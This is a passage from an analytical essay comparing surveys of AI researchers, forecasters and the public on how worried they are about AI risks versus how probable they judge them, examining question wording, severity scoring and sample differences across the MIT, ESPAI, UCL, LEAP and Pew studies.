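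The institute asked indirectly because nobody will be able to measure objectively whether progress up to 2030 was "moderate". A later vote by the panel gives the institute a result to score forecasts against, so it can reward the people who predicted best. The report's author defended treating the answers as probabilities for this reason, as long as the text made clear that they referred to the best-matching scenario. By December 2, 2025, the institute had nevertheless reworded the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario.

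The critic also complained that panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option, and feared that the list would pull their expectations upward. In the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can make coffee. The author replied that the panelists were sophisticated enough to understand that "best matching" would cover slower progress too. Understanding the instruction may not protect them, since the mechanics in the car experiment presumably understood their diagram. Giving a second group a list with a slower scenario would show whether the original list had shifted the panelists' expectations. The author said that LEAP includes tests of framing and promised to share more about them.

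## Studies that asked AI experts about both concern and probability

Wording and answer format can change AI researchers' answers so much that comparing a concern question from one survey with a probability question from another reveals little about feeling. The MIT Delphi study and ESPAI each asked the same people both questions, which removes at least the difference in sample. However, they asked about concern rather than fear, and concern is partly a judgment of what matters. A mismatch between the two answers is therefore only weak evidence of emotion, and a close match would not rule emotion out, since a feeling could influence both.

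### The two questions in the MIT study

Between September and November 2025, Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries, most of them at universities and other research organizations. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, gives the wording of the probability question as "how likely is each of the following levels of harm to occur" from a particular risk over the next five years. Experts answered by dividing 100 points among five levels. "Substantial" harm meant 1 to 99 deaths, "severe" meant up to a million, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million. Each level had equivalents for other kinds of harm. For example, an economic loss of $100 billion also counted as catastrophic.

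Experts answered this question twice for each risk, first assuming that governments and organizations would take no further steps against AI risks ("business as usual"), and then assuming that they would make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts.

MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood* combines each set of answers into a severity score. It numbers the levels of harm from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), multiplies each number by the probability the expert gave that level, and adds the results. For example, if an expert thinks a risk has a 50% chance of causing substantial harm, a 30% chance of severe harm and a 20% chance of catastrophic harm, the score is 0.5 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.7.

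For the concern question, experts saw all 24 risks and chose up to three they were most concerned about "causing harm" over the same five years. They did not rank their choices, because people who tested the survey had found it artificial to rank more than the first few.

Both questions therefore used the same risks, definitions and time period, which makes this a much cleaner comparison than the one between the UCL survey's 3% and ESPAI's 5%. But the answer format differed, and so did the people who answered about each risk.

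### How far the two rankings agree

The table shows the five leading concerns, the five risks with the highest severity scores under business as usual, and overreliance, which Saeri and colleagues single out as a mismatch.

| Risk | Place by concern (share choosing it) | Place by severity score |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 1st (26.8%) | Top three (3.49) |
| Power centralization | 2nd (23.5%) | 4th (3.47) |
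| Disinformation and influence | 3rd (22.1%) | Below 5th |
| Loss of consensus reality | Joint 4th (21.6%) | Below 5th |
| Dangerous capabilities | Joint 4th (21.6%) | Top three (3.49) |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | 8th | 20th |
| Competitive dynamics | Below 5th | Top three (3.49) |
| False information | Below 5th | 5th (3.44) |

"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that an AI system might have. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between companies or countries that leads them to release unsafe systems. "Loss of consensus reality" means that personalized misinformation leaves people without a shared set of facts.

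Three of the experts' five leading concerns are also among the five risks rated most severe. If the two rankings of the 24 risks were unrelated, their top fives would share about one risk on average (5 × 5 ÷ 24), and would share three or more only about 4% of the time. So the experts' concerns are probably related to the severity ratings, at least at the top of the rankings.

Overreliance ranks 8th on one list and 20th on the other, but a single difference of this size has little effect on overall agreement. If two identical lists were changed only by moving overreliance from 20th to 8th on one of them, 12 other risks would each drop one place. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, would still be 0.93. (The squared differences add up to 12² + 12 × 1² = 156, and 1 − 6 × 156 ÷ (24 × 575) = 0.93.) The real correlation must be somewhat lower, because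 several other risks in the table also change places.

Rankings can also make small differences look large. The five highest severity scores differ by only 0.05 on a five-point scale, so slightly different answers could reorder them. With 272 experts choosing, chance could also easily move each concern's percentage by about five points in either direction, enough to reorder the five leading concerns. Nearly three-quarters of the experts left even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, off their lists.

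### Who rated the severity of each risk

Everyone could choose any of the 24 risks as a concern, but experts rated severity only for the areas they said they knew, about eight on average. For weapons and cyberattacks, 84 people said they had the relevant knowledge, so at most 84 rated its severity, while the other 188 could still name it as a top concern. The rankings could therefore differ because specialists disagree with the rest of the panel, even if each person's concerns match their own estimates.

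Saeri and colleagues suggest that specialists may be especially concerned about risks in their own areas. Sjöberg found the opposite among Swedish nuclear waste experts, who saw less risk in the waste than the public did. But those experts worked on managing the waste, whereas many people who study an AI risk presumably chose the subject because they thought it was serious.

The ranking would change only if specialists on some risks raised their scores more than specialists on others. Environmental harm, such as the energy that data centers use, had only 34 raters, the fewest of any risk. They gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 even with pragmatic efforts to reduce it, the same as for weapons and cyberattacks. Yet environmental harm was not among the panel's five leading concerns. The 34 specialists may know something that their colleagues don't, or they may be unusually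 pessimistic about their own subject.

The researchers offer two explanations for the mismatches between the rankings, and the first also concerns expertise. When people consider risks outside their own area, they may choose the ones that come to mind most easily. Overreliance is a plausible example, since an expert on AI hardware may know none of the research on it but often see colleagues accept a chatbot's answer without checking. This explanation would fit the theories of risk and feeling, which predict more worry about dangers people can picture and have experienced.

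But in the MIT study, 111 experts said they knew about overreliance, more than said so for weapons and cyberattacks or for power centralization. Many of the votes for overreliance could have come from these specialists. If so, its familiarity to outsiders would not explain why it ranked higher by concern.

### What the severity score leaves out

Saeri and colleagues' other explanation is that experts may care about harms the severity scale does not fully cover. The scale has ten categories: physical harm, infrastructure damage, property damage, financial loss, environmental damage, toxic content, unequal treatment, human rights, democratic norms and privacy. The study's definition of overreliance includes emotional dependence on AI, weaker social ties and a loss of autonomy, none of which fits easily into these categories. An expert who expects people to slowly stop thinking for themselves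 could name overreliance as a top concern but still rate its severity as low by following the instructions.

The same problem is even clearer for AI welfare, the question of whether AI systems could be harmed or have rights, because no category covers harm to an AI system. The researchers therefore warn against reading its low ratings as a judgment that it is unimportant.

Experts who add up financial losses may show the opposite mismatch, considering a catastrophe quite likely without being particularly concerned about it. When a risk could do several kinds of harm, MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level that any of them reached, so a risk could count as catastrophic without killing anyone. One expert pointed out that a year of unemployment for a million software engineers who had earned $100,000 each would be a "catastrophic" loss, even if society was flourishing. Another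 argued that AI financial scams already cost more than $20 billion a year, or $100 billion over five years. Experts who instead imagined a single terrible event may have given the same risk a much lower probability.

The severity score also treats the steps between levels as equal. A risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, and so does one with equal chances of causing negligible and catastrophic harm (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 5). The first would kill at most 99 people, while the second would have a 50% chance of killing more than a million. Someone who judges risks only by expected deaths should be far more concerned about the second.

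The panel's concerns may follow the chance of catastrophe more closely than the score. Among the five risks with the highest scores, dangerous capabilities (21.5%), weapons and cyberattacks (21.0%) and power centralization (18.0%) had the highest chances of catastrophe under business as usual. These three are also among the leading concerns, while competitive dynamics (16.6%) and false information (12.8%) are not. This is weak evidence, since such a pattern would arise by luck one time in ten and the estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error.

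Misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that conflict with those of people, also ranks differently by severity score than by chance of catastrophe. It is the risk on the list closest to the usual stories about AI causing human extinction. Specialists in misalignment put its chance of catastrophe at about 17% under business as usual, well above the figure for false information, yet false information is among the top five by severity score and misalignment is not.

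Misalignment was outside the panel's top five by both severity score and concern, so the concern question alone can't explain why it did not rank higher. If the panel had ranked it near the top by severity but far down by concern, that would have supported the idea that people worry too little about unfamiliar disasters.

### How a limit of three choices affects the ranking

Experts could rate many risks as severe, but they could choose only three as top concerns. Several commented that the choice was difficult. One wrote, "All the risks presented are very concerning," before naming disinformation, misalignment and a lack of transparency. Experts may therefore be concerned about risks they did not choose.

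The limit also makes similar risks compete for votes. Disinformation and influence received votes from 22.1% of experts, and loss of consensus reality from 21.6%. If the survey had combined them, the combined category would have received between 22.1% and 43.7%, depending on how many experts chose both. It would have come first unless more than three-quarters of the experts who chose one had also chosen the other. Severity ratings don't have this problem, because an expert can give any number of risks a high rating.

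The list also divides disasters caused by advanced AI among several entries. Someone worried about an AI system that helps to make a biological weapon could choose dangerous capabilities or weapons and cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that these two entries overlap. Someone worried about a system escaping human control could choose dangerous capabilities, misalignment or the loss of human agency. So the number of votes each risk received depends partly on how Saeri and colleagues divided the list.

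Competitive dynamics may have ranked higher by severity than by concern partly because a race between companies harms people mainly by causing other things on the list, such as unsafe systems or better weapons. One expert reported revising the severity ratings for competitive dynamics after deciding that some severe harms could be traced back to it. The same disaster can therefore count toward the severity of both the race and the weapon, but an expert with only three votes to show concern may prefer to use one on the weapon.

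Another possible explanation is that experts assumed some effort to reduce the risks when they chose their concerns. With pragmatic efforts, the estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics falls from about 17% to 7%, below the figures for all three risks that led both lists. The assumption could therefore explain why competitive dynamics was not a leading concern, but not why environmental harm and inequality weren't, since both stay above 10% in this scenario.

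### What the experts meant by concern

The experts' written comments are more direct evidence of how they chose. One said that the choice combined how likely a risk was to occur within five years with how much harm it could do. This is close to the calculation behind a severity score. Others used different standards:

- An expert deliberately left out risks that were very probable but that governments or engineers would probably reduce soon, such as privacy breaches. This person chose risks that seemed hard to prevent or reverse, including overreliance.
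- Another chose the loss of human agency partly because they expected people to neglect it, and because the best opportunities to avoid the worst outcomes might come within five years.
- A third chose privacy and security because failures there make many other harms possible, including fraud and election interference.
- A fourth preferred risks that were already causing harm, such as biased decisions in courts and hospitals, to ones that depended on "speculative breakthroughs".

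These standards are reasonable, but most of them concern something other than probability or severity. An expert who thinks a danger is likely and terrible but easy to fix may sensibly choose something else. The comments therefore support the idea that people worry differently about problems they think they can do something about. The first expert was less concerned about risks that people could manage, but the second was more concerned about a risk partly because there was still time to act.

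People can also use the same standard and reach very different conclusions. One expert reported choosing risks by the probability and magnitude of harm, and picked AI cyberweapons, chemical and biological threats, and the neglect of AI welfare. The panel rated the last of these low in severity. The expert and the panel may disagree about how much an AI system's suffering would matter if it occurred, which the severity scale did not measure.

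None of these experts wrote about being afraid, but this does not show that they felt no fear. People asked for a reason usually give one, and someone who chose a risk because of a gut feeling could still write a careful defense of it. The researchers also selected which comments to publish, partly for being concrete and clear, so a comment that said only "this one scares me" would have been less likely to appear.

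Personal experience influenced some choices. One expert, drawing on tests that try to break into AI systems, said they chose cyberattacks and related risks because they had seen attackers adopt AI tools. According to the risk-as-feelings theory, such experience should make a danger more vivid and therefore more worrying. But it also gives a security tester good reason to think that attacks are becoming easier, regardless of how they feel about it.

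The strongest language in the comments sometimes came in response to the probability question. One expert explained a severity rating for false information by writing that it was keeping fascist governments in power, and that governments would therefore never create real incentives to prevent it. The comment sounds angry, but it also contains an argument about incentives, and it is impossible to tell whether the anger or the argument affected the rating more. The comment shows that asking for percentages doesn't keep strong feelings out of people's answers.

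Experts may also choose their percentages partly out of habit. Across the risks, the average severity score fell by 0.36 to 0.53 points when experts assumed pragmatic efforts to reduce harm. That is a narrow range for problems as different as data-center pollution and AI-designed weapons. One expert, who had lowered an estimate by about five percentage points, wondered how much bias there was in suggesting a change of a round number like 5 or 10. If experts often adjust their estimates by a standard amount, small differences between two risks' severity scores may have little to do with how severe the risks are.

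### Could a worried panel have given higher probabilities?

The comparison so far has been between rankings, but concern could also raise the probabilities themselves. Under business as usual, the MIT panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% for AI catastrophes by 2030.

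Much of that gap may come from different definitions of a catastrophe. The researchers point out that the tournament estimates were for events that would kill hundreds of millions of people, whereas the MIT panel's threshold was only a million deaths or a $100 billion loss.

The choice of participants may also have affected the results. Some of the experts had nominated themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more concerned about it than other experts are. They also note that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Emotion may explain this difference. Another possible explanation is that people who have seen good arguments that AI is dangerous are more likely both to join such a panel and to give high estimates, even if they are calm.

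The Delphi method also makes experts' answers harder to interpret, because they read other people's reasons before revising their own estimates. The method is meant to let experts learn from each other's arguments, but an alarming argument can frighten them as well as inform them, and the new estimate does not show whether the information or the fear persuaded them.

### ESPAI's concerns and long-run probabilities

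ESPAI avoided the problem of limited choices by having researchers rate each scenario separately. In the 2023 round, 1,345 respondents rated how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. The spread of false information came first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern. A powerful AI system with wrongly set goals came seventh by the share who said it deserves extreme concern.

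The survey also asked all participants about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence. The mean probability of an "extremely bad" impact was 9%, higher than the median of 5% because a minority gave very high probabilities.

The typical respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance, but ESPAI did not ask how likely each of the eleven scenarios was. Its results therefore don't show whether the wrongly set goals ranked lower by concern than they would have by likelihood, although seventh place seems low for a danger that could lead to extinction.

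This is also why Grace and colleagues cannot tell whether their respondents' concern reflected likelihood or severity. Two researchers could both find substantial concern appropriate for the scenario with wrongly set goals. One might think it has a 2% chance of happening and would end humanity, while the other thinks it has a 60% chance and would cause a few expensive accidents. They would give the same rating, and a single estimate for all extremely bad outcomes would reveal little about their reasons.

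The percentages in the concern ranking measure how many people chose an answer, not how strongly they felt. Suppose all of 100 researchers think misinformation deserves substantial concern, while 40 think an AI with the wrong goals would probably end civilization and the other 60 think the idea is silly. Misinformation would get 100% and the AI 40%, even if those 40 were far more concerned about the AI than anybody was about misinformation. A risk that divides researchers will therefore tend to rank lower than one that everybody takes fairly seriously.

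ESPAI's respondents disagreed about the worst outcomes, and that alone could keep a scenario about an uncontrolled AI out of the top few places.

The four-step scale can also hide differences in the strength of concern. Its highest rating is extreme concern, so a researcher who considers extinction a thousand times as bad as misinformation may have to rate both the same.

The two questions also cover different periods. A researcher who expects high-level machine intelligence in sixty years could, without contradiction, give an extremely bad long-run outcome a 20% chance and think the next thirty years warrant little concern.

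### Comparing each person's own answers

Panel averages may not show whether the people who worry about a risk are the same people who rate it as severe. Suppose half of a panel worries only about weapons and rates only weapons as severe, while the other half does the same for power centralization. Each person's concerns match their severity ratings, but the averages would be the same if each person worried only about the risk they didn't rate as severe.

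Saeri and colleagues have made the data from the MIT study public, which allows a more direct comparison. Within the areas where each expert rated severity, one could check whether the risks they chose as top concerns were the ones they had rated most severe. Differences between specialists and the rest of the panel would not affect this comparison, since the same person would have given both answers about the same risk.

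Such a comparison would use only some of the concern votes. The average expert rated about a third of the list, so if experts' concerns were unrelated to their expertise, only about one of their three choices would be in an area they had rated. The real share may be higher, because at least one expert mentioned their own expertise when explaining their choices. Some experts would still look inconsistent when they weren't, because the severity scale leaves out some harms, such as the weakened friendships that might lead someone to choose overreliance.

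In ESPAI, the equivalent comparison would show whether people who thought wrongly set goals deserved extreme concern also gave a higher probability of extremely bad outcomes. A weak relationship would be more interesting than a strong one, because anyone persuaded that AI will be hard to control has a reason to give both answers. But the questions cover different periods and the concern scale has only four steps, which would weaken the relationship even among researchers whose views were entirely consistent.

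The order of the questions could provide better evidence. About half of ESPAI's respondents rated the eleven scenarios, while almost all estimated the long-run impact. If a random half of the respondents rate the scenarios before giving their probabilities, any difference between the halves beyond chance must come from having done the ratings. Even then, a list of ways AI could go wrong might raise estimates by reminding people of possible causes, as naming one cause may have done in the extinction questions, rather than by making them more afraid.

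## Comparing surveys that asked AI experts different questions

Most published claims about what AI researchers fear come from separate surveys that asked different people different questions. The UCL survey is even harder to compare with the others because respondents described their worries in their own words, and the researchers then decided which answers counted as existential risk.

### How the UCL team sorted the worries

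O'Donovan and colleagues collected 43,325 AI papers that researchers had posted on a preprint server since January 2020. They randomly picked 99,516 of the papers' 165,226 authors and invited them by email in June and July 2024. The final dataset contains responses from 4,260 people, 77% of whom worked at universities or other research organizations. The survey was only in English, but respondents worked in 92 countries, with the largest share (25%) in the United States.

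The worry question received 3,718 answers. The team sorted them by hand after finding that software that groups texts by topic didn't help. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and after discussion the team settled on 51 for the full set. Each answer could go into up to three categories.

Malicious use came first, with 10.6% of answers, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came sixteenth with 3.4%, or about 126 people. With this many answers, chance could change that figure by only about 0.6 percentage points in either direction, but the choice of categories could change it much more.

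Some answers about advanced AI fell into other categories. One researcher's answer, "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", was counted under "safety" (1.6%). (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most mental work.) Another researcher's fear of the "eventual disempowerment of humans" was counted under "disempowerment" (1.0%), although ESPAI's extinction questions explicitly include permanent and severe disempowerment. Two more categories, "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "advanced AI" (2.0%), are also close to existential risk. Adding these four categories to the original 3.4% brings the total to 12.0%, more than malicious use received.

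But 12% is a maximum, because adding the categories counts some answers twice. An answer such as "Rogue AI taking over, human extinction" could fall under both existential risk and alignment. If every answer in the four smaller categories were also in "alignment and control", the combined share would be 4.0%. The published category shares add up to about 137%, so the average answer had nearly 1.4 labels, even though the question asked for one thing.

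Some answers in the 12% are not about extinction either. One answer under "alignment and control" concerned high-stakes decisions made with AI that may not share our interests, which could describe a system for approving loans. "Malicious use" may also include a few people who were thinking of engineered plagues. Karanam, who did most of the coding and acknowledges that it involved subjective judgment, writes that few respondents described the misuse they had in mind. The team's example of malicious use came from someone who wrote, "I am not worried about super intelligent gone-rogue AI itself".

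Combining categories therefore raises the figure for advanced AI but doesn't clearly put it first. Anyone who merges five categories about advanced AI should also be willing to merge malicious use with misuse, for a combined total of up to 20.5%. Karanam concedes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", since a larger group worried about controlling advanced AI, but still considers such fears a small part of the whole.

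The survey also lets us compare answer formats. When respondents could tick several items on a list of ways AI could harm people's lives, they most often ticked disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. Yet only 4.0% of the answers in the text box mentioned privacy. Many respondents evidently thought data misuse was a real harm but not their main worry, and the same could be true of extinction.

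Among the 51% of respondents who agreed that AGI is inevitable, 5% worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. ESPAI's assumption that high-level machine intelligence will exist therefore probably explains part of the gap between the two surveys, but not all of it, because even among respondents who expect AGI, few named these risks.

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude from researchers' worries about AI that the researchers tend to see it as "normal technology" rather than as potential superintelligence. That is hard to reconcile with half of the researchers calling AGI inevitable. The survey did not define AGI, so some may have been thinking of a modest form of it. But a researcher can also expect AI to surpass people at everything and still worry most about criminals using it.

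### How far probability estimates vary

Surveys that ask for probabilities also disagree with one another. The oldest to compare experts with superforecasters is the 2022 forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. For catastrophes caused by AI, Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives medians of 12% for AI experts and 2.1% for superforecasters.

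People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Knowledge of AI does not easily explain this, since it has little bearing on nuclear weapons. A commenter on the announcement suggested that temperament might explain it, because people prone to anxiety may see the whole world as dangerous, and proposed giving forecasters personality tests to find out. It could also be that some people use higher numbers than others, or that some think governments handle emergencies badly, which is a reason to expect all three disasters.

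Karger and colleagues found that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. These believers also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. This bias would also affect optimists, and it doesn't require fear.

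The Forecasting Research Institute's most recent forecasts of major risks come from its regular panel, LEAP, which it surveyed between May 19 and June 10, 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event (at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage) by 2050. If such an event occurs, the experts thought it as likely as not to happen by 2035. The institute reports that forecasters most often expected it to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. These are close to the misuse and malicious use that worried the UCL respondents, so the two groups agree more about the likelier dangers than the surveys' headline figures suggest.

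The panel's estimates fell steeply when the institute asked about an AI-related catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. They also depended on how quickly AI advances before 2030:

| Median expert's estimate of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

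In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical work. The estimate for 2100 is five times as high in the rapid scenario as in the slow one. By coincidence, UCL respondents who considered AGI inevitable also worried about existential risk or alignment five times as often as those who didn't consider it inevitable. The two ratios measure different things, but both suggest that people's views of AI risk depend heavily on how capable they expect AI to become. A researcher who says 2% and one who says 10% may agree about how dangerous powerful AI would be and disagree only about when someone will build it.

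People who work on preventing such disasters give much higher estimates. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people who attended a meeting on existential security in 2026. When asked in February for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", they gave answers from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The question did not mention AI, and one respondent said most of their probability came from indirect effects such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

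This survey and ESPAI's extinction questions both asked for the percentage chance of nearly the same outcome, but the safety leaders' median was five times ESPAI's usual 5%. The most likely reason is that people who think extinction is improbable rarely make a career of preventing it. According to the survey's write-up, respondents had probably already concluded that the risks deserve dedicated work. One critic in the comments estimated that the meeting represented perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety.

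| Survey | People asked | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| ESPAI, 2023 | Authors at AI venues | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% or 10%, depending on wording |
| *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, 2026 | People working on existential risk | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% |

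The medians in the table differ by a factor of more than 60, although every survey asked for a probability. The surveys did not all ask about the same outcome, and "disempowerment" is broader than extinction. One safety leader put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of disempowerment. Even so, who is asked seems to matter at least as much as rewording the question did in ESPAI.

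The safety leaders' priorities did not simply follow their probability estimates. Asked where their community should direct more or fewer resources, 43 of the 59 wanted more for preventing people from using AI to seize power. The average answer leaned slightly toward fewer resources for preventing AI systems from seizing power themselves. Some respondents may have thought this problem already gets enough money. Like the experts in the MIT study who left out dangers they expected others to fix, they could consider a risk serious without wanting to give it higher priority.

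*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) found a similar divide between professions among 111 AI experts. They rated the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average was 1.57 for safety researchers, 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship, but a difference of nearly two points on a five-point scale is large.

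Answers to similar-sounding statements did not always match. In Field's survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Since these add up to 120%, at least a fifth of respondents agreed with both. The two views can be compatible, because someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still take it seriously. A journalist who saw only one of these results could report that many experts dismiss the risk or that most are concerned about it, depending on which result it was.

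Field also had each expert rate the statements before and after reading one of four randomly assigned texts. One text was a vivid scenario of the near future, and another was a news article that did not mention existential risk. This is close to an experiment on how feeling affects AI experts' judgments, but the vivid text also contains arguments, so any difference it made could come from the feeling or the arguments. The experts also rated their agreement with statements rather than giving probabilities.

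### Do experts and the public differ in worry or in expectation?

AI experts usually express more optimism about AI than the public does. In the UCL survey, 9% of researchers thought that AI's risks outweigh its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public in a 2023 survey by the Office for National Statistics. Fewer than 1% of the researchers did not think AI could have a positive impact on people's lives, compared with 36% of the public.

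*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a larger American comparison. In the second half of 2024, the Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults from a national panel and 1,013 experts drawn from the authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences. On the LEAP panel, however, the experts gave a major harm event a much higher probability than the public did.

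| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Pew) | 15% | 51% |
| AI's impact on the United States over 20 years will be positive (Pew) | 56% | 17% |
| AI's impact on the United States over 20 years will be positive (LEAP) | 57.5% | 42.0% |
| Chance of a major AI harm event by 2050, median (LEAP) | 62% | 35% |

The first three rows show overall verdicts, in which benefits can make up for harms, while the last shows expectations about harm alone. This difference could explain why the public seems to worry more while the experts seem to expect more harm. Almost everybody would agree that car crashes will kill more than 50 people next year, but most are still glad that cars exist. Similarly, an expert can expect a disastrous cyberattack and still think that new medicines will more than make up for it.

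LEAP's superforecasters held both views. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they gave the harm event a median of 70%, higher than either of the other groups, and were also the most likely to expect a positive overall impact, at 69.8%. The panel's experts expect faster progress to increase both harms and benefits. In the institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, their median forecast for deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 is 1.65 million with slow AI progress and 500,000 with rapid progress. Someone who expects AI to be powerful therefore has reason to give high numbers to both kinds of question.

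When surveys ask about particular harms, experts no longer look consistently calmer than the public. In Pew's survey, 70% of experts and 66% of the public were highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI, and 55% of each group were highly concerned about biased decisions. But only 25% of experts were highly concerned about job losses, compared with 56% of the public. The Imagining the Digital Future Center at Elon University found experts more pessimistic than the American public about AI's effect on privacy (79% to 66%), elections (67% to 51%) and wealth inequality (70% to 37%). Its experts were not a scientific sample, so the result may reflect whom the center invited more than the views of experts in general.

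A fair comparison of worry with expectation has to ask about the same harm, and Pew's questions about jobs come close. Experts were less concerned than the public about job losses and also less likely to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years (39%, compared with 64% of the public), so the two groups ranked in the same order on both questions. The gap in concern was somewhat larger than the gap in expectation, at 31 points to 25, but experts also have less to lose. Of the experts, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public, and people can reasonably worry less about layoffs they expect to happen to somebody else.

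Human relationships may be an exception. On the LEAP panel, 68.4% of experts and 66.7% of the public expected AI to make people worse at forming meaningful relationships. In Pew's survey, 37% of experts and 57% of the public were highly concerned that AI would lead to less connection between people. The groups had nearly the same expectations but quite different levels of concern, which is consistent with experts having similar beliefs but weaker feelings. But the surveys polled different people almost two years apart, and views could have changed in between.

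LEAP's "public" is also unusual. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, it consists of about 1,400 people, most of whom were especially engaged participants in earlier research. The institute reweights their answers to match the national population. Reweighting can correct for differences in age or education, but not for differences in outlook between keen volunteers and people who ignore surveys. This may be why 42% of LEAP's public expected a positive impact when only 17% of Pew's did, even though the two groups of experts gave almost the same answer. Changes in opinion between 2024 and 2026 may also have contributed. A more typical sample could give the harm event a higher or lower chance than 35%.

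The public's lower estimate could also come from knowing less about AI. Experts know that the threshold for a "major harm event" is low for a technology that may soon help run power grids and weapons, while many other people may have imagined the kind of disaster shown in films. The difference between 62% and 35% is not evidence that experts are more afraid, and the difference between 15% and 51% is not evidence that they consider disasters less likely.

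### The dispute over which question to ask

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL argue that ESPAI leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk or concern. They wanted to learn what researchers would bring up without being shown a list of disasters, and they do not regard their worry question as a rough substitute for a probability.

The criticism is fair as a criticism of many headlines about ESPAI, which reduced a wide range of answers to a single 5%, but less fair as one of the survey itself, which also asked about concern. False information ranked first in ESPAI's concern ratings and third among the UCL worries, so the two teams' results on this were fairly similar.

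Probability questions can also measure the uncertainty and disagreement that the UCL team says they hide. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in LEAP's forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty. The UCL question cannot separate the two, because an answer of "misinformation" counts once whether the respondent is certain that it will ruin democracy or wrote the first thing that came to mind.

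Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take part in the 2023 round of ESPAI but declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that some of the questions tell respondents to assume that machines will one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. He argues that almost any answer based on that assumption could support an alarming conclusion.

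This is a good objection to the question about long-run impact. Someone who thinks such machines are impossible has to suppose they exist and then say how badly things would turn out. But ESPAI's three extinction questions don't make that assumption, and the answers to them were no less alarming.

Dietterich also complains that the survey focuses on how much people should worry instead of carefully analyzing each risk. This complaint is odd because the survey asks for percentages, and it suggests that a probability question can feel like a question about fear to respondents. Someone who reads the word "extinction" several times in 15 minutes may well conclude that the researchers want to know how frightened they are.

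The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven took part in ESPAI and later regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Naming a mechanism may not lower the estimates as critics expect, however, since the version that named loss of control as the cause had the highest median. Dietterich proposes funding careful research on each risk, because survey respondents don't have to justify their predictions. LEAP partly addresses this concern by collecting written reasons, and Murphy and colleagues analyzed 1.7 million words of them.

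Grace replies that nobody can avoid guessing. A government that decides whether to regulate a technology or speed up its development is guessing how large the technology's harms and benefits will be, even if no one writes the numbers down. Where reliable models don't exist, Grace prefers the guesses of many informed people to the unstated guesses of whoever is in charge. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates that need closer study, and does not claim that they are accurate.

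This is a good reason to ask for probabilities, but other questions are useful too. An official deciding how much to spend on preventing an AI catastrophe needs some idea of its likelihood, which a list of worries won't provide. The UCL answers are more useful to an official who wants to know which problems researchers see in their daily work or would like help with. A forecasting tournament probably wouldn't include a question about how likely the public is to misunderstand AI, yet 5.4% of the UCL answers were about this.

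### Response rates and missing people

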